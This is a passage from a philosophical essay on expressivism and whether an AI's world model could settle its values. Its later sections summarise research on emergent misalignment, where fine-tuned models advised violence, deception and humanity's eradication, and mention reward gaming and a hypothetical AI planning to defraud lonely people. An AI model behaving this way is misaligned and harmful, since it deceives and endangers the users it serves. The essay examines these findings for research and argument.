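Gibbard accepts this reasoning but denies that step 1 alone entails the conclusion. Step 1 is a finding in psychology. Accepting step 2 means planning to trust such judgments, which is being disposed to make the same judgments oneself. Without that plan, I know only what I would think in certain circumstances, as I might know what I would think after three glasses of wine. Someone who believes that dispassionate people are poor judges of what parents owe their children could accept step 1 and reject step 2 without missing a fact or misunderstanding a word.

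This counts against any theory, like David Lewis's, that defines value by what people would want in ideal conditions. If the theorist lists the conditions in descriptive terms, we can still ask whether to trust judgments made in those conditions. If "ideal" means that we should trust those judgments, the definition is no longer purely factual.

Gibbard doesn't think the gap has to cause trouble in practice. If you are late for work and will run over and kill a child unless you stop your car, you ought to stop, and nobody needs to reconsider how to weigh a life against punctuality. If people were ever as sure about which conditions of judgment to trust, psychology could settle the disputed parts of ethics in practice, though the meanings of moral words would still leave the questions open. Gibbard says we have not reached that point.

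### What consistency rules out

A planner who makes no mistakes in logic has consistent plans. Plans are inconsistent when no complete plan could contain them all. The father can't consistently plan to save as many children as possible, whoever they are, and also plan to save his daughter at the cost of two others. Either plan is consistent on its own. He must also make the same plan for situations that are alike. If he thinks he ought to rescue his own child, he has to allow that a stranger in the same position ought to rescue his, and many fathers would readily accept this.

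Inconsistency can be hard to see. Gibbard borrows an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser. You must play Russian roulette with a six-chamber pistol. In one case it holds one bullet, and you can pay to remove it. In the other it holds four, and you can pay to remove one of them. Most people would pay less in the second case. But the four-bullet game gives the same chances as a two-stage game in which you first play with three bullets and no way to buy yourself out, then, if you survive, play with two bullets and can pay to remove both. In either game you have one chance in three of surviving if you don't pay, and one in two if you do. In the two-stage game you decide whether to pay only if you survive the first stage, and removing two bullets to empty the pistol is surely worth more than removing one to empty it. So you should pay more in the four-bullet case than in the one-bullet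 case.

Gibbard finds this convincing, though he notes that experts dispute whether all the conditions behind such arguments are demands of reason. Even if they are, they don't determine how much anyone should care about staying alive. A man who doesn't care at all can consistently pay nothing in either game. Decision theorists have shown that anyone whose choices meet the conditions acts as if she were maximising expected value on some scale, but the theorem doesn't specify which scale. The hedonist and her opponent at the dying woman's bedside can both meet the conditions, the hedonist with a scale that measures only pleasure and her opponent with one that gives weight to truth.

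More reasoning won't supply the scale either. If we keep asking a planner why she counts one consideration in favour of another, she will eventually reach something she gives weight to for no further reason, such as the fact that an act would hurt. Gibbard calls giving weight in this way an intuition, and says that to treat an intuition as one we ought to trust is, again, to plan to rely on it.

### Hare's archangel

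Hare's early view left the informed person just as free to choose. In an unpublished paper of 1949–50, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagines being an interpreter in a Japanese prison camp who tries to persuade the commander not to send sick men to work on the railway. Hare had himself been a prisoner, building the line from Siam into Burma. Once the interpreter has explained what the choice will mean for the men, Hare writes, "I can only leave him to choose".

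By *Moral Thinking* (1981), he believed that the commander had much less choice, at least if he wanted to know what he ought to do. Hare describes an "archangel", a being with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses, such as partiality to itself. He argues that archangels would never disagree about a moral question. Applied to the river, the argument runs:

1. If I judge that the father ought to rescue his daughter, I prescribe the same for every situation with the same general features, whichever person in it I might be.
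2. In one such situation, I am a child in the near canoe.
3. If I fully grasp what that child wants, and how strongly, I now want just as strongly that someone should rescue me if I were in that child's place.
4. My preferences about that situation now conflict, and I resolve the conflict as I would resolve any other among my own desires, in favour of the stronger.
5. So anyone who reasons in this way gives equal weight to the equally strong preferences of everyone affected, and reaches the same verdict.

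This is a form of utilitarianism that aims to satisfy preferences as far as possible. An archangel would presumably favour rescuing the two children. It might also approve of parents who are too attached to their own children to do so, since Hare thought people usually do better by following simple principles and feelings than by attempting such calculations.

The Stanford Encyclopedia expresses doubts about step 3. I can imagine what it was like for Napoleon to want victory at Waterloo and still be glad that he lost. Hare answers that "I" is partly prescriptive, so in supposing that I am Napoleon I already prescribe, other things being equal, that he get what he wants. This avoids deriving a prescription from a mere fact. But it also means someone could understand Napoleon's wishes perfectly and not share them, as long as she didn't suppose, in Hare's sense, that she was Napoleon.

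Elstein (2013), in *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, defends Hare but finds counterexamples to step 3 as well. I know that if I were addicted to heroin I would want it, but I needn't now want to be given it in that case. If I falsely believed that crisps were healthy, I would want to eat a lot of them, but I don't now want to have them in that case. Elstein therefore restricts the step to preferences that reflect a person's interests, after correcting for ignorance and irrationality. The mistake about crisps is factual, but the addict's only mistake may be about what is worth wanting. Dismissing the craving as irrational would then require the kind of judgment that the argument was supposed to deliver.

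Step 4 fails when more than two people are involved, as they are at the river. Hare has me compare my own preference with one other person's at a time, so the wishes of the two children in the near canoe are never added together. Elstein proposes carrying each person's preference back to the actual situation and weighing them all together there. This assumes that every preference I come to share this way counts as a moral reason. Elstein thinks it does, because I am already letting it influence my moral judgment.

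The father might object that, as a universal principle, parents should give extra weight to their own children. Hare treats such a principle as one more preference, which should prevail only if it is strong or widespread enough. The difficulty is greatest with those he calls fanatics, such as someone who wants homosexuals imprisoned and is prepared to prescribe that he be imprisoned if he were one. If everyone's ideals count, enough fanatics could outweigh their victims. If we leave ideals out when we imagine ourselves in other people's places, the fanatic still has his own, and Hare conceded that we could not then argue with him. Elstein replies that the fanatic can't consistently count a preference that he knows others have no reason to count. But a man with a sincere moral ideal doesn't regard it as a preference that counts only if others have reason to count it.

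Sobel, in *‘Objective Prescriptions’, a Possible ‘Patch’ for Universal Prescriptivism*, draws from the argument a consequence that Hare never stated. If archangels can't disagree, every judgment that someone ought to do something corresponds to a statement of fact, namely that archangels would agree in prescribing it. This looks like the descriptive equivalent that Hare had always denied "ought" could have. Sobel offers it as a repair, though a critic could use it against Hare, because it would help with the embedding problem. Sobel suggests that someone who says "If he ought to reveal his sources, he will" is supposing only that archangels would prescribe that he reveal them.

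On Sobel's proposal, however, the judgment entails the fact, but the fact doesn't entail the judgment. Someone can admit that all archangels would prescribe a certain act and add, without contradiction, that she doesn't prescribe to the world. She lacks the commitment to follow the archangels, which Sobel includes in the meaning of every "ought" judgment as a kind of command. What archangels would prescribe is therefore like what I would judge in Gibbard's ideal conditions, since neither settles what to do without a commitment to follow it. The main difference is that Gibbard doesn't assume that everyone would reach the same verdict in those conditions.

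Hare also thought that anyone can decline to ask moral questions, which is why he still held that no "is" entails an "ought". But this leaves very little open to people who do ask them. Suppose someone knows that an act would best satisfy everyone's preferences and asks, "But ought I to do it?" If Hare's argument relies only on what "ought" and "I" mean, she has misunderstood a word or failed to follow the reasoning. Yet her question sounds just as sensible as the questions Moore put to Bentham and other utilitarians. Elstein sees this problem and bases the demand for universal prescriptions on what it takes to be an agent, not on the meaning of "ought". Doubting utilitarianism would then be a mistake but not a misuse of language. However, people could no longer opt out of moral questions as Hare allowed, because nobody who acts can decline to be an agent.

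### Whether more information makes a better judge

Blackburn offers no procedure for settling whether a sensibility responds better after taking in more information. On his account, the answer depends on someone's standards. An army doctor may have seen so many deaths that another hardly moves him, while a newly arrived nurse weeps. The doctor knows more about death, but whether this knowledge has corrected his feelings or blunted them is not a further fact about him that the nurse could discover. People will answer differently depending on whether they admire his steadiness or think that a death deserves tears.

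Our reasoner knows how she would respond if she were calmer, or older, or had grown up poor, but she has to rely on her other standards to decide which of these changes would be improvements. Hare defines his archangel partly by its lack of human weaknesses, and deciding which traits are weaknesses also depends on one's own standards. The father at the river may think that a man who felt no more for his own daughter than for two strangers had lost something, and would not be a better judge for it.

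### Knowing what one ought to do in two senses

Blackburn held that a person can grasp any fact and still ask what to do about it. Clarke-Doane (2026) applies this point to moral facts in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, which discusses *Good as Usual* (2025) by the realist Timothy Williamson. Williamson holds that norms and values resemble other features of reality, and that we can know and describe them in similar ways. He thinks every moral predicate stands for a property, so it isn't remarkable that "good" does. Clarke-Doane agrees that this kind of realism is easy to defend, but argues that it doesn't give people what they wanted from it.

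Suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five, and that we know this. Another community guides its choices by a rival notion, "ought*", as we guide ours by "ought", and people ought* not to kill the one. Both statements are true, so the visitor to Moral Twin Earth still has to choose between the two standards. Telling her that she ought to do what she ought to do doesn't help, since she also ought* to do what she ought* to do. Learning which property the English word "ought" stands for wouldn't help either, because that is a fact about English. In *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, Clarke-Doane presents the argument as a more radical version of Moore's. In addition to Moore's gap between descriptions and "good", Clarke-Doane finds one between "good" and what to do.

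Williamson suggests that one community's notion may be more natural, meaning it marks a deeper division in reality. Clarke-Doane replies with an example from Matti Eklund, in which two communities use different words for "tasty" and one word happens to pick out foods that contain a certain chemical element. That would not show that the people who use it have better taste. If a realist says that we ought to follow the more natural notion, the rival community can say that we ought* to follow the more natural* one.

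Clarke-Doane thinks the only theorists who avoid the problem are those who, like Gibbard, treat the question of what we ought to do as the question of what to do. On Gibbard's view, the visitor's situation can't arise as described. The rival community uses "ought*" to express plans, so "ought*" means the same as our "ought", and the community disagrees with us about killing the one. A visitor who accepted both judgments would be planning both to kill the one and not to.

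In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (2024), Clarke-Doane uses a suggestion from Paul Horwich to support the practical reading of moral disputes. If people who argue about morality were only after the truth, we might expect them to become agnostic when they can't agree. Perhaps they keep arguing because they disagree about what to do.

Risberg (2023), in *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, accepts that a question stays open, but he thinks that judgments about what we ought to do are beliefs and that only the question of what to do calls for an intention. That question can arise without a rival community. Someone may know that morality requires her to promote the common good and that prudence requires her to look after herself, and still wonder which requirement to follow. If Risberg is right, someone could have complete moral knowledge and still not have decided what to do. But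 "Is it good?" would be an ordinary question of fact, so the openness of Moore's question would need some other explanation.

Risberg and Gibbard differ about someone who says, "I know that I ought to do it, all things considered, but shall I?" Risberg can take her at her word, whereas Gibbard has to say that she is of two minds, as he did of the person who backs down from a bully. So Clarke-Doane's argument is awkward for Gibbard as well as for realists. The more natural it seems to ask whether to do what one ought to do, the harder it is to believe that judging one ought to do something already involves planning to do it.

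### Whether some plans are irrational

Suppose the father at the river knows every natural fact and has consistent plans, but leaves all three children to drown because rescuing anyone would ruin his shoes. Many realists would say that he is irrational, because there is conclusive reason to rescue somebody. They would add that a question isn't open just because an irrational person can answer it badly. On this view, someone who knows that he ought to act is rationally required to intend to act.

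An expressivist can call the father irrational too. For Gibbard, calling him irrational means ruling out plans like his, even for the case of being a man who cares only about his shoes. Gibbard denies that "irrational" names a further fact that the father has overlooked. Clarke-Doane replies that there is also a rival notion, "rational*", which requires that anyone who knows he ought* not to do something intends not to do it. A philosopher who wants to be rational can be sure that she is, but she still has to choose between being rational and being rational*.

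This reply proves less than it seems to, because we can invent rival notions for any subject. A woman who sees rain through the window has evidence that it is raining. We could define "evidence*" so that the same sight supports the belief that it is dry, but she isn't left wondering whether to believe that it is raining. Clarke-Doane means his argument to cover what we ought to believe as well as what we ought to do, so he could accept the parallel and say that even conclusive evidence doesn't settle what to believe. But then the openness arises wherever people have to make up their minds, including about the weather, and nobody concludes that "It is raining" expresses an attitude instead of describing the weather.

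A realist can also say that, for a clear-headed person, knowing that she ought to act already settles what to do. Clarke-Doane answers with a dilemma. If "settles" names a factual relation, there is a rival relation, "settles*", and the person has to choose between them. If it doesn't, an attitude or an intention closes the question. The realist can accept the second horn without much loss, since everyone agrees that deciding to wade into the river is forming an intention. But she denies that judging that one ought to wade in is the same state of mind as deciding to.

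## Whether an AI's model of the world could settle what it values

Nobody knows every natural fact, but AI developers are building systems that know far more facts than any one person. Such a system contains a world model, an internal representation of how things are and what will happen, which it uses for prediction. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, form theirs mostly by learning to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text. Someone might hope that a good enough world model would eventually show a system what is worth caring about. Expressivism suggests an argument against this hope:

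1. To judge something good or right is to favour it or plan for it.
2. A world model represents only how things were, are or will be.
3. No representation of how things are, however complete, entails that whoever has it favours or plans for anything.
4. So no improvement in a system's world model entails that the system judges anything good or right.

An agent's evaluative stance is what it favours, opposes and plans for. In Gibbard's tables, a better world model crosses out rows, and a perfect one would leave a single row with all its columns. The world model can include every fact about what people value. A system might know that most nurses oppose lying to patients, just as it knows that most nurses work shifts, but that only rules out worlds in which most nurses don't oppose it.

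Cognitivists reject the first premise. A naturalist who thinks goodness is the promotion of human welfare will say that a complete world model contains the facts about what is good, whatever words the system uses for them. But knowing these facts may not motivate the system to act on them. So a naturalist who rejects motivational internalism agrees with the expressivist on the practical point that a system could have a perfect world model and not care about human welfare.

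### What the argument leaves open

On this argument, learning can still change a stance, because a fact can change what someone favours without entailing that she should favour it. On Blackburn's account, attitudes are responses to beliefs, so new beliefs often produce new attitudes. New facts can also change plans. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system aims to shorten waiting times and learns that patients miss fewer appointments if they get a text message the day before. It will start planning to send messages, but the fact settles what to do only together with the aim the system already had.

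The argument also doesn't show that a system of any intelligence could have any stance. That claim is roughly the orthogonality thesis, put forward by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, which says that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Expressivism is a view about what moral judgments are, not about which agents are possible. The meaning of "has a heart" doesn't entail "has kidneys", yet every healthy vertebrate has both. Similarly, something other than meaning might tie high intelligence to certain goals. Perhaps anyone who plans is committed to respecting other planners, as some followers of Kant think, or perhaps nobody can learn to solve hard problems without learning to care about other people.

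An expressivist has to rule out such links before accepting the orthogonality thesis. Hare's later view is harder to reconcile with the thesis than Gibbard's, because Hare thought all-knowing archangels could never disagree about a moral question. A realist can also accept the thesis, as long as she thinks moral beliefs need not motivate anyone.

### Whether almost any goal can go with high intelligence

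Armstrong points out in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal is to become much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't function. Armstrong therefore defends a restricted version, on which highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal that is simple enough to use and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

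Armstrong starts by observing that we can turn any measurable goal into a signal that rewards an agent for achieving it. Theorists have described an ideal agent, AIXI, that would maximise whatever reward signal it received, though no real computer could run it. Armstrong imagines giving such an agent a goal and asking it to design a smaller AI that could exist in our world and pursue the same goal. Anyone who thinks no intelligent agent could have this goal must say that the designer would fail, however much time and material it had. They must also say that no pattern of rewards and no evolutionary pressure could produce an efficient agent with the goal, and that a rich and determined human society could not achieve the goal.

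This argument works well against the view that intelligent agents couldn't pursue certain goals effectively. It is weaker against the view that an intelligent agent would give up certain goals once it understood them. A society might pursue a pointless goal very efficiently because an enemy had threatened it, but it would want the goal only as a means. Armstrong deliberately sets moral realism aside because he wants to know which motivations people could build into an AI. He remarks that a moral anti-realist might find the thesis too obvious to need defending, but an expressivist who finds it obvious is relying on more than expressivism.

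The thesis needs a different defence against people who think that understanding would change an agent's goals. Dung offers one in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). Bostrom imagined a superintelligence, an AI far superior to humans in intellect, whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that if people can ask whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence can too. Dung agrees that it could ask, and that it might answer ethical questions better than any human. But he sees no reason why it would act on the answers, since changing its goal would mean fewer paperclips.

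Dung's reply assumes that an agent will revise a final goal only if doing so serves the goals it already has, but people seem to revise their deepest aims. Dung suggests that an AI's final goals may be more like our drives to breathe and eat, which we don't revise. Even hunger strikers, who override the drive to eat, still feel it.

The mathematician Olle Häggström has an argument from moral realism that avoids the question of why the system would want to change. As Dung presents it, the argument runs:

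1. There are objective moral truths.
2. People can know these truths, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

These premises are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, though Dung notes that realists are probably less likely than others to be internalists. Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, so it doesn't guarantee that an intelligent system will make one. A superintelligence might write "Killing is wrong" and then turn everyone into paperclips. An internalist should conclude only that it was using "wrong" in Hare's inverted-commas sense.

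Häggström could reply that such a system isn't a superintelligence, because people know that killing is wrong and it doesn't. But the paperclip-maker would still be superhuman at everything else, so the reply offers no reassurance. The expressivist can say that the system lacks opposition to killing, which no skill at prediction would give it. The realist has to say that it has overlooked a fact, although it can predict every physical event and every sentence that moral philosophers will write.

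Railton raises a more empirical challenge to the thesis. He suggests that learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other, so that removing one ability would damage the other. If so, an immoral superintelligence would be less likely, though still possible. Dung responds by pointing to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its designers specify. Game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles collecting points without playing the game as intended. Dung admits that nobody knows whether such arbitrary rewards could train a system to solve the full range of problems people face.

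### Predicting what people call wrong

In 2020, researchers released the ETHICS benchmark to test whether language models could match people's verdicts on justice, duties, virtues and everyday morality. According to *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), tests of this kind found that models agreed with people in clear cases, but in complicated ones they were uncertain or they exaggerated people's biases. Later models became much better at estimating what people in general think, which is one part of the task.

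*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) uses 555 scenarios that pair 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. In an earlier survey, 555 Americans had rated samples of these scenarios from 0 for extremely inappropriate to 9 for extremely appropriate. The researchers asked several models to estimate the average rating of each scenario. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings were, and GPT-5 did better than 97.8 per cent of participants. The models still made some strange mistakes, such as GPT-4.5's estimate of 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people had rated 7.72 on average.

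These ratings concerned manners more than morals, but a system could learn in the same way to predict which acts people call wrong. Even if its predictions were perfect, it would be using "wrong" only in inverted commas. An anthropologist who had lived for years among Hare's cannibals might know exactly which men they would call good and still be horrified by scalp-collecting. She could still ask whether those men were good. For a system that only predicts, the meaning of "good" would also leave that question open, but the question might never arise in practice because the system would have nothing to decide.

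Strimling and colleagues think the models can fairly be compared with people, because someone who rates belching in a lift is mostly estimating a shared standard, not stating a personal preference. If so, the human participants were also using "appropriate" partly in inverted commas. That is plausible for manners but less so for cruelty, where most people are stating their own view as well as other people's.

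A system can match people's moral verdicts without sharing their attitudes, so a high score on a test of how well it matches those verdicts doesn't show that it has a moral stance. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar raise a related concern in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests may not adequately assess the moral reasoning needed in real uses of language models.

### Changing conduct without changing knowledge

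If a world model doesn't determine a stance, it should be possible to change how a system behaves while leaving most of what it knows intact. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on nothing but insecure computer code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that when people asked the model about other subjects, it suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, told users to electrocute themselves and advocated the eradication of humanity. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

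Domingues and colleagues then fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen datasets that others had used to produce the effect. They scored the models on eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humanity, and left out questions about the fine-tuning topic. They also tested the models on school science, arithmetic and following instructions. In the table, a shift of 0 means fine-tuning did not change a model's behaviour, and a shift of 1 means the model behaved as badly as the test could record.

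| Model | Average shift towards bad behaviour | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Llama-3.3-70B moved almost a third of the way towards the worst possible score and lost less than two points of ability. One of the eight behaviours, making up facts, has little to do with values, but the model's scores for deception, discrimination and hostility to humanity all moved further than its average score did. Fine-tuning on good answers to the same questions had almost no such effect. Ministral-3-14B lost more ability, so part of its shift may come from incompetence.

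Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method didn't reach some parts of its network. An earlier model from the same family, Qwen3.6-27B, changed a great deal in *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026). It was fine-tuned on wrong answers to harmless questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. As the mathematical answers used in fine-tuning went from slightly wrong to nonsensical, the proportion of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 per cent to over 60 per cent, with little loss of general ability. The model now wrote wrong answers, but when given a choice of answers, it still assigned the highest probability to the true ones.

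The same researchers then taught the model one false fact at a time, such as a false outcome of a recent event. Some training examples simply asserted the falsehood, following instructions never to admit that it was false. Others described in detail a world in which it was true. The model absorbed the detailed descriptions more deeply, according to a measure based on its internal activity, but they caused less misalignment than the bare assertions did for 11 of the 12 facts. If changes in conduct simply followed changes in the world model, the descriptions should have affected conduct more. Misalignment was greatest when the model still represented the truth internally but asserted the falsehood.

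These results count against the idea that learning never changes a stance, since training on harmless factual questions changed how the model answered ethical ones. They also suggest that what a model represents and how it behaves can change separately. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, found a clearer separation in two smaller models. Fine-tuning on answers written in a malicious character led the models to express malice on other subjects but barely changed their scores on a broad test of knowledge. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice reduced their knowledge but produced almost no malice. Su and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed a clear intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or plainly unethical. This narrow definition may explain why they found less misalignment from wrong answers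 than Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did.

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without further training, by altering its internal activity as it writes. In one test, Llama-3.3-70B gave no misaligned answers until researchers fine-tuned it on risky financial material, after which 40.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering the model towards honesty, using a pattern of activity taken from the original model, then cut the rate to between 21 and 24 per cent.

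In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training examples. Earlier researchers had reported that a little further training quickly restores good behaviour, but this recovery mostly disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. The sizes of these effects are therefore less certain than their existence.

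None of the experiments tests expressivism directly. A cognitivist can say that fine-tuning changed the models' moral beliefs, or that it changed only how the models acted on them. General tests of ability also don't directly show whether a retrained model could still predict which acts people call wrong, which is the kind of knowledge that matters most here.

### Whether models' verdicts are steady enough to be a stance

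If we describe these changes in conduct as changes of stance, we assume that the models have a stance. We can check this with Hare's rule that a moral judgment covers every similar case. If a model has a moral stance, its verdict on a quarrel shouldn't depend on whether the person describing the quarrel was involved.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, carried out something close to this test. They collected 2,939 accounts of personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, and asked four models from 2024 and 2025 who was to blame. Small changes, such as a different location or time of day, altered 7.5 per cent of the verdicts. This is about what we should expect from chance, because the models disagreed with themselves in 4 to 13 per cent of cases when they saw the same account again.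 Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3 per cent. The format of the task mattered even more. When the researchers changed the order of verdict and explanation, or moved the instructions, a model's verdicts agreed only about two-thirds of the time.

Some of these reversals may be reasonable. A person who tells her own story may leave out whatever makes her look bad, so a careful judge might discount a first-person account. The models also changed their verdicts most often where nobody was clearly at fault, and people might do the same. But whether the explanation comes before or after the verdict seems morally irrelevant.

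*User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (Fourie, Ray and Manicom, 2026) describes another experiment, in which the users' jobs affected the ratings. Over 12,000 conversations, two small models inferred the user's job, such as judge, social worker or casino pit boss, and then rated how wrong one act was on a scale from 0 to 100. The user never expressed a moral opinion. GPT-4.1-mini's average rating varied between professions by 36.8 points for depriving someone of pleasure and by 36.2 for breaking the law. It rated cheating most harshly when talking to a pit boss. Ratings for killing, by contrast, averaged 99.5 in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and hardly varied.

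The steady rating for killing and the shifting ratings could reflect a firm stance and a weak one. They could also come from a system that used "wrong" in inverted commas, to report the standards of whoever was asking, since judges and pit bosses agree about killing and differ about cheating. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to see whether the model condemned killing to users who approved of it, and whether it refused to help them.

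Some evidence of inconsistency is weaker than it looks. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three small models about cases such as lying to a dying mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. They translated the answers to differently worded questions into logical formulas and checked them for conflicts. When the wording appealed to rules and duties, 78 per cent of pairs of answers about the mother conflicted, but the average over four cases was 25 per cent. Their method counted one pair as conflicting even though a thoughtful person might say both that the morality of the lie depends on motives and consequences and that it depends on weighing honesty against harm.

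More capable models may give more consistent moral verdicts. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that emotional cues reversed up to 20 per cent of the verdicts of seven models, but that more capable models were less susceptible. But consistency would not prove that a model has a stance, because a model could be perfectly consistent while only predicting one group's verdicts. Whether it has a stance depends on whether its verdicts also guide what it does.

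### Attitudes in human text

The argument from expressivism treats an AI's world model as separate from its values and containing only facts. But a language model learns to continue human writing, in which people often praise, blame, recommend or plead, so it learns to praise and blame too. If its developers then turn it into an assistant that acts on what it writes, some of those attitudes may guide its conduct, and it would have acquired them in the same process as its knowledge.

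Some evidence fits this idea. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers can detect broad moral categories in a model's internal activity, even though nobody trained it to use them. Emergent misalignment is also easier to understand if models learn facts and attitudes together. Su and colleagues think that fine-tuning changes a model's character, a general tendency that governs its answers on every subject. In human writing, people who knowingly give others dangerous code tend to be malicious in other ways, so a model that has learned this connection may become more broadly malicious when it is trained to write such code.

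This is a good reason to doubt that a language model's stance will be arbitrary. But the internal categories show only that the model distinguishes what people call fair from what they call unfair, and a con artist can do that without valuing fairness. Learning two things together also doesn't make one entail the other. Children usually come to like their family's food as they learn what the family eats, but a child can learn this and still hate the food.

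A system that chooses among actions also already has a stance, in Gibbard's broad sense, because it rules something out when it books one flight and not another. The second premise of the argument is therefore true only of the part of such a system that predicts. Facts can then settle a great deal for the system as a whole, as they do for anyone who has adopted the pleasure plan and finds out what gives the most pleasure. But they do so because of the system's plans, which it would need even if its predictions were perfect.

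Expressivism may not apply to AI at all. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) considers future systems that could work out moral principles, intend to act on them and revise them when they conflict. Lu says such systems would have an ethics of their own, and argues that the usual forms of expressivism fit them badly because they could do all this without emotions or desires. The usual form of cognitivism may not fit either, since such systems might not have beliefs in the human sense.

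Lu's objection is strong against Ayer, who thinks a moral judgment expresses a feeling, but weaker against Gibbard. Gibbard thinks judgments about what to do express something close to what Lu calls an intention, a plan-like state that commits an agent to a course of action and requires no feeling. Moral wrongness is harder to fit in, because Gibbard explains it through guilt and resentment, which an AI might never feel. But he also thinks people can plan for the case of being someone else, so an AI could plan to feel guilty in the case of being a person who has betrayed a friend. If this seems too artificial, we could say that the AI judges what to do as we do but lacks our concept of wrongness.

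Lu denies that current language models have an ethics of their own, partly because their apparent values come from rules and feedback that their developers impose. But Hare thought that people also get their first principles from those who bring them up, so an imposed origin can't be the whole reason. Lu thinks the models still lack the ability to work out and revise principles for themselves, as Hare's learner driver does when a child runs into the road.

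### Where a stance can come from

If the argument is right, an AI's stance has to come from its training, its design or the attitudes it already has, and developers can't expect a better world model to supply it. Armstrong draws the same lesson from the orthogonality thesis, arguing that designers will have to work carefully to give an AI the goals they value. A realist who thinks moral beliefs need not motivate has the same reason to be careful, so the advice doesn't depend on expressivism.

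Lu describes an "expressivist system" as one that learns to predict and maximise people's approval, and warns that it would reproduce their prejudices. The warning is sensible, but expressivists distinguish expressing approval from reporting it, so their view doesn't recommend such a system. Anyone who builds a system to do whatever people approve of is adopting a plan of deferring to them. The system's world model can predict what they approve of, much as psychology could find out what Gibbard's ideal judges would say, but the designers supplied the plan to act on those predictions and decided whose approval counts.

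People can judge an AI's values by their own. Suppose a system with an excellent world model plans to befriend lonely people and cheat them out of their savings. It may have made no factual mistake, and its plans may be consistent. On Blackburn's quasi-realist view, people who call the plan wrong are opposing it no matter who has it, so they need not concede that it is right for the system. But telling the system more about loneliness may not change its mind. If it already gives weight to people's distress, the information may lead it to change its plans; otherwise, the information may only help it choose victims.
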